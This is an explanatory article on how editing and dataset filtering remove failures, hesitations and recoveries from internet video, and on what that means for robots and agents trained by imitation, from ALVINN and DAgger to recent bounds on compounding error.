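# Missing failures, recoveries and retries in edited internet video

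## How agents learn from video and what editing can remove

Robots and software agents can learn tasks by imitating recordings of people, and the internet holds far more such recordings than any laboratory could make. Much of that footage is edited video, meaning that someone selected, cut or re-shot it before publication. Building a shelf might take an hour, during which the builder drills one hole too far to the left, pauses to look at the wall, and backs out a crooked screw and drives it in again. The published tutorial might last two minutes. A raw recording, which is continuous footage with nothing cut for viewers, would include the whole hour.

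An agent that copies the two-minute edited video may do well while the work goes to plan, but have no example to follow when a screw goes in crooked. Whether this makes the agent unreliable depends partly on what it learns from the video and partly on its other training data.

Researchers want to train robots on video because robot data is scarce. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that general-purpose robots will need large and varied training data, that robot data is slow and expensive to collect, and that video could supply much of what is missing. The largest video dataset in their survey, InternVid, holds about 760,000 hours from YouTube. DROID, a well-known public collection of robot demonstrations, holds 350 hours, according to *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026).

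### Policies and behaviour cloning

A policy is the learned rule that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Researchers write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a given observation o. For a robot arm, o might be a camera image and the current joint positions, and a might be the next set of joint angles.

The most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer logs the robot's state, the camera images and the movements. During training, the model receives one moment from the log and predicts what the robot did next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference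 between the prediction and the real action. Formally, it maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over every recorded moment t, where π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action aₜ given the observation oₜ.

That sum includes only situations that appear in the recordings. If no demonstrator ever had a crooked screw, no term in the sum concerns crooked screws, and the policy's behaviour when a screw is crooked depends on how the model extrapolates from other situations. The policy can still end up with a crooked screw through its own small mistakes, each of which may make the next one more likely (compounding error).

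This limit also matters to people who hope an agent can copy human behaviour instead of being given explicit goals. If an agent can imitate a good builder, nobody has to define a good shelf, but the agent can copy only the behaviour in the record, and a record of clean work leaves out what a careful person does after a mistake.

Even unedited video is harder to imitate than a teleoperation log. A log pairs each observation with an action of the robot that will use the policy, while a video supplies only the observations. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that human videos are not "action data" for robots, because the person on screen never issued a robot command. A human hand can also move in more ways than a simple gripper, so several hand movements may correspond to the same robot command, and some have no workable robot equivalent.

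Video also doesn't record touch or force. A viewer can see the drill enter the wall but not how hard the builder leans on it. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that human video leaves the robot's control problem "underspecified". Their paper covers egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn on the head or body and shows roughly what the wearer sees. It gives a closer view of the hands than most online footage, but Feng and colleagues note that the picture moves whenever the wearer's head turns and that the hands often drop out of view.

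### Copying, features and prediction

Surveys group methods for learning from video in different ways. To understand the effects of missing failures, it helps to distinguish between copying actions from video, learning visual or motion features from it, and learning to predict what happens next.

Methods that copy actions must first infer them from the video. VideoManip, which the CMU Robotics Institute describes in *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*, translates people's handling of objects into movements for a multi-fingered robot hand. Other systems use an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken between video frames. Still others learn "latent actions", compact codes for the change from one frame to the next, and later need robot data to map these codes to real commands.

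Missing recoveries probably do the most direct harm here, because without them the policy has no example of what to do in a bad state. The valuable footage shows what the builder does in the minute after the mistake. Footage of the mistake itself isn't necessarily good to copy. McCarthy and colleagues observe that policies "prefer expert data", which makes sense because a policy that clones the whole hour will also learn, to some extent, to drill the hole too far to the left.

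Feature learning needs less information from the video. Engineers train a network on footage to turn images into compact descriptions of objects and movement, then use robot data to train a policy on those descriptions. *Masquerade* (2025) also tries to reduce the difference between human and robot bodies. Its pipeline paints a robot over the person in ordinary videos, trains a vision network to predict where the robot will move, and finishes training with a small set of real robot demonstrations. If the videos contain no slipping cups, this kind of training does little to make the network distinguish a firm grip from a failing one.

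The problem is easiest to see in networks that estimate progress towards a goal. Some treat the number of frames left in a video as the distance from success, which makes sense only if the person in the video is competent and finishes the task. *ReWiND* (2025) trains a network to score a robot's progress, using demonstrations that the researchers assume are successful. To supply the missing failures, they play part of each video backwards. If a hand reaches for a cup and grasps it, the reversed footage seems to show the hand dropping the cup and withdrawing. This method can imitate only failures that look like success in reverse, so reversing a video of a good grasp can't produce an example of a cup breaking.

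A world model predicts what will happen next given the present scene and a proposed action, and many researchers now build such models from video predictors. McCarthy and colleagues think these models may learn from non-expert footage more easily than policies can. A clumsy attempt still obeys the laws of physics, so a clip of a shelf falling off the wall is useful to a predictor even if it doesn't show anyone putting the shelf back up. Without such clips, the model may predict success for actions that fail.

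All of these routes still need robot data. According to *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of video-based manipulation, video supplies knowledge of how events unfold over time, while robot data or interaction connects that knowledge to executable behaviour. Robot data could also supply the recoveries that the video lacks, but it often contains few. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a dataset of teleoperated demonstrations. A dataset can therefore come close to success-only data (every example ends in success, with few or no recoveries) even without video editing.

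### Failure, hesitation, recovery, correction and retry

Editing can remove several kinds of event from the hour of shelf-building, and an agent would learn different things from each, so "mistakes" is too loose a word for them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An outcome or state in which the task, or a step of it, has gone wrong | The screw sits crooked in the bracket |
| Hesitation | A pause, slowing or change of movement before or during an action | The builder holds the drill over the pencil mark, then stops to check the level |
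| Recovery | Behaviour that brings the task from a failed or unfamiliar state back to a workable one | The builder backs the crooked screw out |
| Correction | Behaviour that completes the current step directly from a bad state, without first going back | The builder pushes the screw straight while still driving it in |
| Retry | A new attempt at a step after a failed one, usually following a recovery | The builder sets the screw in the bracket again and drives it home |

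Hu and colleagues distinguish recovery from correction by where the behaviour ends. Suppose a robot gets into trouble at time t and a person takes over the controls. The person's actions are a recovery if they end in a state like those that successful demonstrations pass through before time t, and a correction if they end in a state like those that come after t. A recovery can therefore undo progress. Judged as a step towards a finished shelf, it is wasted motion, so an editor would have an obvious reason to cut it.

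*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that recordings of people recovering from failures can show when a robot should retreat, realign or retry, and how much it should adjust, even though the robot cannot use the hand movements as commands.

Cutting out hesitation is less clearly a loss. A pause may mark the point where the builder noticed a problem, or it may come from an unrelated interruption, such as a phone call. A policy that copies pauses without information about what prompted them could stall.

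### Never uploaded, cut out, or filtered away

Some failures are missing because nobody filmed them or put the film online. *Hollywood in Homes* (2016), a project that paid people to act out everyday activities in their own houses, gives the reason: "boring videos have no viewership". An hour of someone putting up a shelf badly would presumably attract few viewers too.

Footage that a search fails to find may still exist. *STAIR Actions* (2018) notes that people enter or leave rooms in a great many YouTube videos, but nobody tags these actions. *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (2019) avoided this problem by collecting videos of daily routines instead of searching for actions by name. These videos contained an average of thirty different visible actions in five minutes. Such footage may also contain small, unlabelled failures and recoveries. Karcini and colleagues list failure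 recovery among the things human videos contain, and some people upload failures on purpose. Idrees and Choi (2026), in *Track-and-Complete*, used six failed attempts from a public collection of such clips to train simulated or physical humanoid skills.

Other failures are filmed but then edited out. In a forum poll, *Feedback on JangaFX/VFX For Games Tutorials (Poll inside)*, one maker of visual-effects tutorials asked viewers whether to leave mistakes in so that people can learn from them, or edit them out and re-record until the take is right. One respondent suggested cutting the mistakes to save time and explaining them in a voice-over. That is a sensible compromise for human viewers, but a policy that learns from the images alone would lose the recovery.

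Dataset builders then remove more. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) assembled HowTo100M, a collection of 1.22 million instructional YouTube videos, to teach models how words relate to images. They dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, because these were often of poor quality or "amateurish", and all videos longer than 2,000 seconds (just over 33 minutes). The remaining videos average 6.5 minutes. The unedited hour of shelf-building would be too long to include, and a beginner's version might well fail both tests. These rules were reasonable for matching speech to pictures, but the dataset has since been used for other purposes. Feng and colleagues list it among the training sources of GR-2, a robot-control model.

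Builders of world models filter video heavily. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports cutting 35 million hours of raw video into more than 6 billion clips and keeping about 4% of them. The previous version of the pipeline kept 30%. The filters remove clips with distortion, overlaid text, poor picture quality or unsuitable amounts of motion. They do not test whether the person in the clip succeeds, so the 4% figure doesn't show how many failures they removed.

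The motion filters are the most likely to remove hesitation. *PAN* (2025), which describes another world model, reports rejecting clips that stay still until the end. Such clips could show a frozen title screen, but they could also show a person thinking before acting. NVIDIA discarded near-static robot recordings and sped up those with overly slow movements to keep a consistent pace. If a robot slowed down because it was close to something fragile, the sped-up video would no longer show that caution.

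Cutting long videos into clips can separate an error from its repair. HowTo100M's clips last 4 seconds on average and NVIDIA's last 5 to 60 seconds, so a crooked screw may end up in one clip and the second attempt in another, if both are kept. *Sekai2* (2026), a video dataset for interactive world models, splits videos at the editor's cuts because a model might otherwise learn that a crooked screw can straighten itself between one frame and the next. Splitting there prevents this error but cannot recover the footage the editor removed.

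Filtering is easier to reverse than editing because the builder still has the rejected clips. The Sekai2 team found that their motion filter alone would have removed stationary observation entirely. They ran a separate selection on clips that failed only that test and returned 5,608 to the dataset, or 7% of the newly collected total.

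## What makers of tutorials cut out

A few video makers have told researchers what they remove from their footage. *AVscript* (Huh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight experienced blind or low-vision creators, conducted while designing an editing tool. Five said they edit out visual or audio mistakes, and four said they cut unimportant footage to keep a video short. Three remove "um"s and "ah"s, two remove pauses in their speech, and one mentioned cutting a wrong answer to a viewer's question. They usually made cuts to hold people's attention.

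One tutorial maker plans his cuts while filming. If he drops something, he says aloud not to use the earlier part, so that he can find the place later. That remark would be a good label for the failure, but he deletes it along with the footage.

Eight people can't represent everyone who uploads a tutorial, and these eight had unusual difficulty with editing. Editing software is hard to use with a screen reader, so some blind and low-vision creators upload videos with less editing than they would like. Sighted creators may cut more. "Mistakes" here includes both stumbling over a word and dropping an object, but most of the examples concern speech.

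Spreadsheet tutorials offer examples closer to a failed task. For *My toxic trait is thinking I'll remember this*, Drosos, Sarkar and Gordon (2024) interviewed eight makers of Excel tutorials, who averaged more than 790,000 followers. One said that a mistake as small as clicking the wrong tab can lead to another take. The slip might be acceptable in a long YouTube video, but a clip for TikTok or Instagram usually lasts less than a minute and has no room for it. Another creator complained about having to restore the workbook after a mistake so that viewers wouldn't see traces of it. A third cuts footage of Excel loading data because nobody wants to watch it.

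The same researchers read 360 comments on 90 Excel videos, and 26 of the comments were about missing steps. In one case, a creator had prepared the data before recording, and a viewer following along got stuck. In another, the creator made a mistake but cut out the fix, which confused a viewer who had expected to learn it. Another 65 comments came from people whose own spreadsheets had done something the tutorial didn't show, such as returning an error. These viewers could ask the creator for help, which a policy trained on the same video couldn't do. The counts don't show how common the problems are, because the researchers chose videos that already had several comments about difficulties.

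Creators sometimes pay someone else to remove mistakes. *VideoDiff* (2025), a paper about an AI editing tool, describes a freelance editor whose client wanted raw footage of someone setting up an internet-connected device turned into a polished tutorial without the mistakes. He said a rough cut of a video that long usually takes about two hours, and he had made this one in five minutes. The tool also reported cuts it hadn't made. If tools like this become reliable, creators who now leave in small errors to save time may start removing them.

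Guides to video production encourage this tidying. *An Interdisciplinary Guideline for the Production of Videos and Vision Videos* (Karras and Schneider, 2020) draws on books and guides from several fields to advise software professionals. It describes editing as the stage for removing distracting material that the camera recorded by accident. Many editors would presumably count a fumbled attempt as such material.

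### What a learner loses with each cut

Cutting a failed attempt, cutting a wait and refilming a step affect the training data differently, even though the resulting videos can look equally smooth. The table shows an invented spreadsheet example of each, as a sequence of states with the actions in italics.

| Edit | What happened | What the published video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a failed attempt | Empty cell → *type formula with wrong range* → error → *undo* → empty cell → *type formula with right range* → correct total | Empty cell → *type formula with right range* → correct total |
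| Skipping a wait | Empty sheet → *start import* → loading bar → *wait* → data in place → *sort* → sorted data | Empty sheet → *start import* → data in place → *sort* → sorted data |
| Re-shooting a step | First take: empty cell → *type formula with wrong range* → error. Camera off: *reopen saved workbook*. Second take: empty cell → *type formula with right range* → correct total | The second take only |

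When a tutorial leaves out a failed attempt, everything it shows still really happened. An agent can learn the right formula from the video, but it won't see how to undo a wrong one.

A slightly later cut could do more damage. If the editor leaves the error on screen and then jumps to the correct total, an inverse dynamics model would infer a single action that turns the error into the total, although no such action took place. Cuts are harder to hide in videos of physical work. Undoing a formula restores the spreadsheet exactly, but a hole in the wrong part of a wall leaves a mark even if the builder fills it.

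Cutting a wait usually matters least, because the person did nothing during it. An agent that learns from the edited video might still expect data to load immediately and try to sort an empty sheet. More is lost when the person was using the wait to check for trouble. Someone heating oil in a pan, for example, may look idle while watching for smoke.

Re-shooting is the hardest edit to detect. It can remove a failed attempt as completely as cutting does, but the second take is continuous, so software that looks for cuts will find none. The creator's unused footage may not show the recovery either, if the camera was off while they reset the workbook by reopening a saved copy. Even a recording of that reset might be of limited use to a robot, which can't undo a broken egg that way. The second take is also practised, so it probably contains fewer hesitations than an ordinary first attempt.

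### Tutorials compared with unedited work

The most direct way to measure what editing removes is to compare the full recording of a job with the edited version. Surgeons made this comparison in *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)* (Khazali, Bachi and colleagues, 2023) to find out whether examiners could judge a surgeon from a short video. Students on a master's course in keyhole gynaecological surgery had to submit four-minute videos of their operations, which they edited themselves. The researchers also asked for the full recordings and obtained 17 usable pairs.

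The full recordings had a median length of 31 minutes and 29 seconds and totalled almost ten hours. The edited versions totalled at most 68 minutes, so the students removed at least 88% of the footage. Two expert surgeons scored both versions of every operation twice, out of 100, for tissue handling, coordination, speed and safety. Both experts gave the edited versions a higher average score each time, by between 4.9 and 9.9 points.

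None of these differences was statistically significant, and Khazali and colleagues conclude that edited videos are representative of a surgeon's skill. The evidence for that is weak, because scores varied widely between operations and 17 pairs are too few to detect a modest difference reliably. Three of the four comparisons also used a test that treats the two versions as unrelated groups, which can miss a consistent gain within pairs.

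Another problem is that the experts could fast-forward through the full recordings. One spent 139 minutes on the ten hours of footage and the other 93, so they may have skipped many of the moments that the students had cut. Khazali and colleagues think self-edited videos probably leave out mistakes and risky movements. They argue that an expert can still recognise skill in what remains, but they acknowledge two older studies in which scores for edited videos agreed poorly with live assessment or full-length footage. Even if they are right about examinations, an overall score doesn't show how many recoveries the edited videos kept.

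Researchers who study surgical videos on YouTube don't have the full recordings, but they can check which stages of an operation appear. *Beyond surgical showcase* (Ozcan and Gunes, 2026) examined 39 videos of a robot-assisted operation to remove part of the rectum. The median video lasted under 11 minutes. All but one showed the surgeon cutting through the tissue of the pelvis, which is the most visually striking part. Only 14 showed the leak test, in which the surgeon checks the new join in the bowel. The number of views had no significant association with how complete a video was.

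Eye surgery videos have a similar gap. In *Evaluation of quality and utility of YouTube vitreoretinal surgical videos*, surgeons assessed 39 videos of operations on the gel inside the eye. In about 80% of their evaluations, they found no check of the line that carries fluid into the eye. This matters to learners because surgeons often discover problems through such checks. Neither study can establish whether the surgeon cut the check from the video, never recorded it or never did it. Both studies also counted stages of an operation, and a video can include every stage but no mistakes.

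Researchers have good measurements of unedited programming because some programmers livestream their work and leave the recordings online. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, analysed 30 hours of such recordings by 11 professional developers. In their study, a debugging episode began when an error appeared, or when the developer noticed a wrong result or started to reproduce a reported fault. It ended when the developer fixed the problem or gave up.

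The researchers found 89 debugging episodes, or roughly one for every eight minutes of ordinary programming. Debugging took more than 15 hours and programming took 13. Most episodes lasted no more than a few minutes, but a few lasted over 100, and the longest quarter accounted for most of the debugging time. An editor could shorten a tutorial a great deal by cutting only that quarter. Some episodes began with a fault that somebody else had reported, so the 15 hours include planned repairs as well as recoveries from the developer's own mistakes.

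Alaboudi and LaToza did not analyse edited tutorials in the same way, so the size of the difference is unknown, but viewers and broadcasters think there is one. For *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming*, Chen, Lasecki and Dong (2020) interviewed 14 people who broadcast their programming and 12 who watch. One viewer complained that many people edit their videos so harshly that they show a program written from start to finish with no mistakes and nothing looked up. A broadcaster compared prepared videos to a performance that can be shot again. Several broadcasters found live work easier for this reason, and one said she didn't care about the risk of making mistakes.

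Live video can also leave out work. Chen and colleagues report that viewers were dissatisfied when broadcasters pasted in code they had written earlier. Pasting hides the attempts that led to the code, as an edit would. People who agree to be watched may also choose projects they expect to go reasonably well.

### Mistakes that stay in, and how to count them

Published tutorials still contain some mistakes. Some programming teachers leave theirs in deliberately, to show beginners that experienced people make them too. Other creators don't notice theirs. Commenters on the Excel videos pointed out wrongly selected cells, faulty data and keyboard shortcuts that didn't match the ones the creator named aloud. A mistake that the creator never notices misleads an agent that copies actions, because the video presents the wrong action as correct and doesn't show a correction.

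No one seems to have published a measurement of how often recoveries appear in a large collection of web video. The 3.68% figure from the previous section is for teleoperated robot demonstrations, and there is no good reason to assume that YouTube has the same share.

Researchers could search transcripts for phrases such as "oops" or "let me try that again" to find videos to inspect, but people would still have to watch them because the narration often doesn't match what is on screen. Miech and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen pairs of clips and captions from HowTo100M and could see at least one object or action that the caption mentioned in only 51% of them. Some of the mismatch is harmless, as when a cook greets the audience or describes the next step early. But a transcript search would also miss silent recoveries and turn up mistakes that the creator describes but has cut from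 the picture.

*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to record errors in video. The researchers filmed 94.5 hours of eight people cooking 24 recipes in real kitchens. In some recordings the cooks followed the instructions, and in others they made errors, many of them on purpose. Annotators marked the start and end of every step, described any error and put it in one of seven categories, such as a wrong measurement or a missing step. A second person reviewed the labels. Peddi and colleagues also compare their dataset with earlier ones. All of the earlier datasets with errors came from recording sessions or simulation, and they list YouCook2, a collection of YouTube cooking videos, among those without errors.

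Counting recoveries would require one more label for each error, to show what followed it. The person might recover, correct the step directly, try again, or carry on without noticing, or the video might cut away. Cuts should be counted separately because a video that jumps from a burnt pan to a finished meal contains a failure but no recovery.

The work would be manageable. If about 3% of videos contained a complete recovery, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about one percentage point. At HowTo100M's average length of 6.5 minutes, the sample would total 108 hours, only slightly longer than the cooking dataset. The sample should include the long and little-watched videos that HowTo100M left out.

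Such a count would tell engineers what an agent can see in the videos, but it wouldn't show how much editing had removed. For that, researchers would need the raw recordings, as Khazali and colleagues had for surgery. They could then work out whether creators cut recoveries more heavily than other footage:

selection ratio = (recovery time kept ÷ recovery time filmed) ÷ (total time kept ÷ total time filmed)

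A ratio of 1 would mean that editors keep the same share of recoveries as of footage overall, and a ratio near 0 would mean that they remove almost all recoveries. Suppose a creator films for an hour, spends six minutes recovering from mistakes, and publishes a six-minute video with six seconds of recovery. The creator has kept 10% of the footage but only 1.7% of the recovery time, which gives a ratio of about 0.17. Turning off the camera to fix a mistake before re-shooting a step would distort the result, so the researchers would have to ask creators to leave it running between takes.

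## Why good driving did not teach a network to steer back

A recording can lack recoveries even if nobody edits it, because people who are good at a task rarely make mistakes they need to recover from. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem around 1990 while teaching a neural network to steer a converted Chevy van. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), received a low-resolution camera image of the road and produced a steering direction.

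The network in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of a human driver. The scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, and each came with the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. A scene drawn from near the verge therefore came with a curve leading away from it. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real driving, but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

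Drawn scenes took about six hours of computing to generate, and a network that had trained on gentle bends had trouble with a sharp one. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next version, which trained on live camera images while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour. The driver's current steering direction served as the correct answer for each image.

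This was behaviour cloning, and it had the weakness Pomerleau had predicted. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back if it strayed.

### Recoveries made from shifted images

Pomerleau used software to make 14 extra images from each camera image rather than asking his driver to swerve. The software shifted the view seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so the van appeared up to 1.75 metres from its true position. To keep the perspective right, the software moved the nearby road at the bottom of the image further than the distant road at the top.

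It also changed the steering direction to suit each new position. Under the seven-metre rule from the 1989 paper, a van 0.25 metres off the centre of a straight road would follow a curve with a radius of about 98 metres, while a van 1.75 metres off would need a much tighter curve, with a radius of about 15 metres.

The network trained on a changing set of 200 images. In each cycle, the original image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 old ones. Ten of those were the images that the network already handled best, so that a long straight road wouldn't make it lose its ability to take bends. The software chose the other five at random, to clear out images from moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

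After about 50 cycles, or five minutes, the network could steer along stretches of road it had not been trained on, at speeds up to the van's maximum of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau didn't report a run without the shifted images, so we can't tell from his paper how much they contributed.

The method works for roads because simple geometry can closely approximate the view from half a metre to the left and give the right steering correction. Simple geometry isn't enough for a crooked screw, because software can't produce an image of one by shifting the pixels of a straight screw sideways, and the right correction depends on how firmly the screw is stuck.

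### How one mistake leads to more

The van's problem is an example of covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent's own actions lead it into. Unlike most machine learning programs, a policy affects its own later inputs, because a bad turn of the wheel changes what the camera sees. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

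The argument is short. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. In situations that the expert reaches, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert would be, so the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε. After that, it may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs T − t + 1. Adding up the possibilities gives:

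extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Researchers usually quote the simpler and looser limit εT². Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which the cost grows this fast, so no proof can remove the square without further assumptions.

The result improves if the policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves this by considering runs in which the expert takes over partway through. If the expert takes over one step later, the policy makes one more decision, which is a mistake with probability ε. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert handles everything afterwards. Each one-step delay then adds at most uε on average. After T delays the policy controls the whole run, so the extra loss is at most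 uεT.

The assumption that recovery is possible is reflected in u. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is permanent, as when a robot drops its only egg, u can be as large as T, and the cost again grows with the square of T.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is on course. If it never returns after a mistake, its chance of still being on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, the expected time off course is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, which is about 37 steps.

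Now suppose that an agent with the same error rate returns with probability one half at each step off course. In the long run, departures and returns balance:

0.01 × (share of time on course) = 0.5 × (share of time off course)

This puts the agent off course about 2% of the time, or 2 steps in 100. The gap widens as the task gets longer.

| Length of task | Steps off course, never returns | Steps off course, returns with probability ½ per step |
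|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 2 |
| 1,000 steps | 901 | 20 |

Even a weak ability to return to course can help an agent more than copying more accurately. If the first agent halved its error rate to 0.5%, it would still spend about 22 of 100 steps off course. To get down to 2 steps, it would need an error rate of about 0.04%, or one mistake in 2,500 steps. An agent with a 1% error rate and a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step would spend about 8 steps off course.

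These figures assume that every off-course state is equally easy to leave, but in real tasks some are harder to leave than others. They still suggest that more hours of flawless work from edited tutorials may lower an agent's error rate but do little to help it get back on course after an error.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

To get training data from the situations that a policy reaches itself, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm named DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

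1. An expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy attempts the task while the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. For each of these situations, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The computer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

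The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, because a poor policy may otherwise collect a lot of data in places a better policy would never visit.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uεT or less. Here ε is the lowest average error any single available policy could achieve on all the situations collected. If the model is too simple to represent both ordinary driving and recoveries, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes that the loss function is strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the loss functions of deep networks generally aren't.

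DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because most of the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off under its policy.

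In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of getting unstuck and would stay pressed against obstacles. More expert data didn't help either. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the training data then included the actions the planner would have taken in those positions, and later policies learned from them to get free. The best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

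The researchers also tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its last guess to help with the next. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Covariate shift was probably milder here, because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input and doesn't affect the image of the next letter.

DAgger remains a standard method, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches it as one of three foundational approaches to deep imitation learning. But DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer questions, and someone who uploaded a shelf-building tutorial can't be asked what they would have done after a robot's mistake.

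Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) note in *DART* that, even with an expert available, labelling is tedious, a physical robot may enter dangerous states while its policy is still bad, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing. Engineers working on modern robots often let a person take over the controls instead.

### When the square disappears

Behaviour cloning often works better than the εT² limit suggests. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes.

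In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough data, ε can fall towards zero, so its product with the square of T stays small. Spencer and colleagues found that common benchmarks are in this regime. They trained behaviour cloning on 25 expert runs for each of seven simulated control tasks, and it usually came close to the expert. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to reveal the compounding errors that engineers have seen in self-driving cars.

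One such error concerns braking. In a recording of a human driver, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, because a driver who is braking usually continues to brake. A policy that receives its own last action as input may come to rely on it. If the policy then brakes once by mistake, that action becomes a strong cue to brake again, and the car can stay stopped.

In the hard regime, the model can't represent the expert exactly, and the expert never visits some situations the learner gets into. The εT² error is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again.

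Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these extremes "Goldilocks". The model is still imperfect, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner reaches a situation and how often the expert does. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of CuεT and εT². Given a simulator, the researchers' method can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to the expert's rare but useful moments.

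Editing could push a problem from the Goldilocks regime towards the hard one. Suppose an expert spends 1% of the time off course and the learner spends 10%, so C is about 10. With u = 1, ε = 1% and T = 100, the limit on the extra cost is 10 steps. If an editor removes nine-tenths of the off-course footage, C rises to about 100 and the limit becomes 100 steps, the length of the whole task. If the editor removes all of it, C is infinite and reweighting cannot replace the missing footage.

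Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a more optimistic result. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which amounts to maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ), the usual training objective. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

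expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available in a run, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear separately. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. With enough demonstrations, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run becomes small, and it doesn't increase with the length of the run. At worst, a departure can ruin the whole run. The learner doesn't need to be able to recover because it so rarely goes wrong.

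The result also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern models do. Under these conditions, consulting the expert as DAgger does can't improve the guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues show that the square can return when the expert acts partly at random, as people do. They didn't study in depth what happens when the model can't represent the expert.

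Their theorem assumes complete runs, so it is less reassuring for edited video. If gusts of wind sometimes push the van sideways, complete recordings include the expert's responses, and the learner can copy them. An editor who keeps only the calm drives removes those responses, but the learner will still encounter gusts when it drives.

### When the error grows even faster

The result from Foster and colleagues is useful mainly when a policy can match the expert's action exactly, as it can when choosing which key to press. A steering angle or joint position can take any value in a range, so the policy will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarged an error by 10%, a one-millimetre error would exceed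 13 metres after 100 steps.

This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance fade by themselves. The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady its own machine but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which machine the learner has. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Whichever expert the learner copies, it risks making corrections that amplify its own errors.

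The theorem covers simple policies, whose actions change smoothly with the situation and depend only on the present state. It doesn't cover some more complex policies popular in robotics, including diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on a fingertip, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

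These results come from systems designed to be difficult. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and its performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as the task got longer. Exponential growth is therefore a risk to guard against, but many tasks won't show it.

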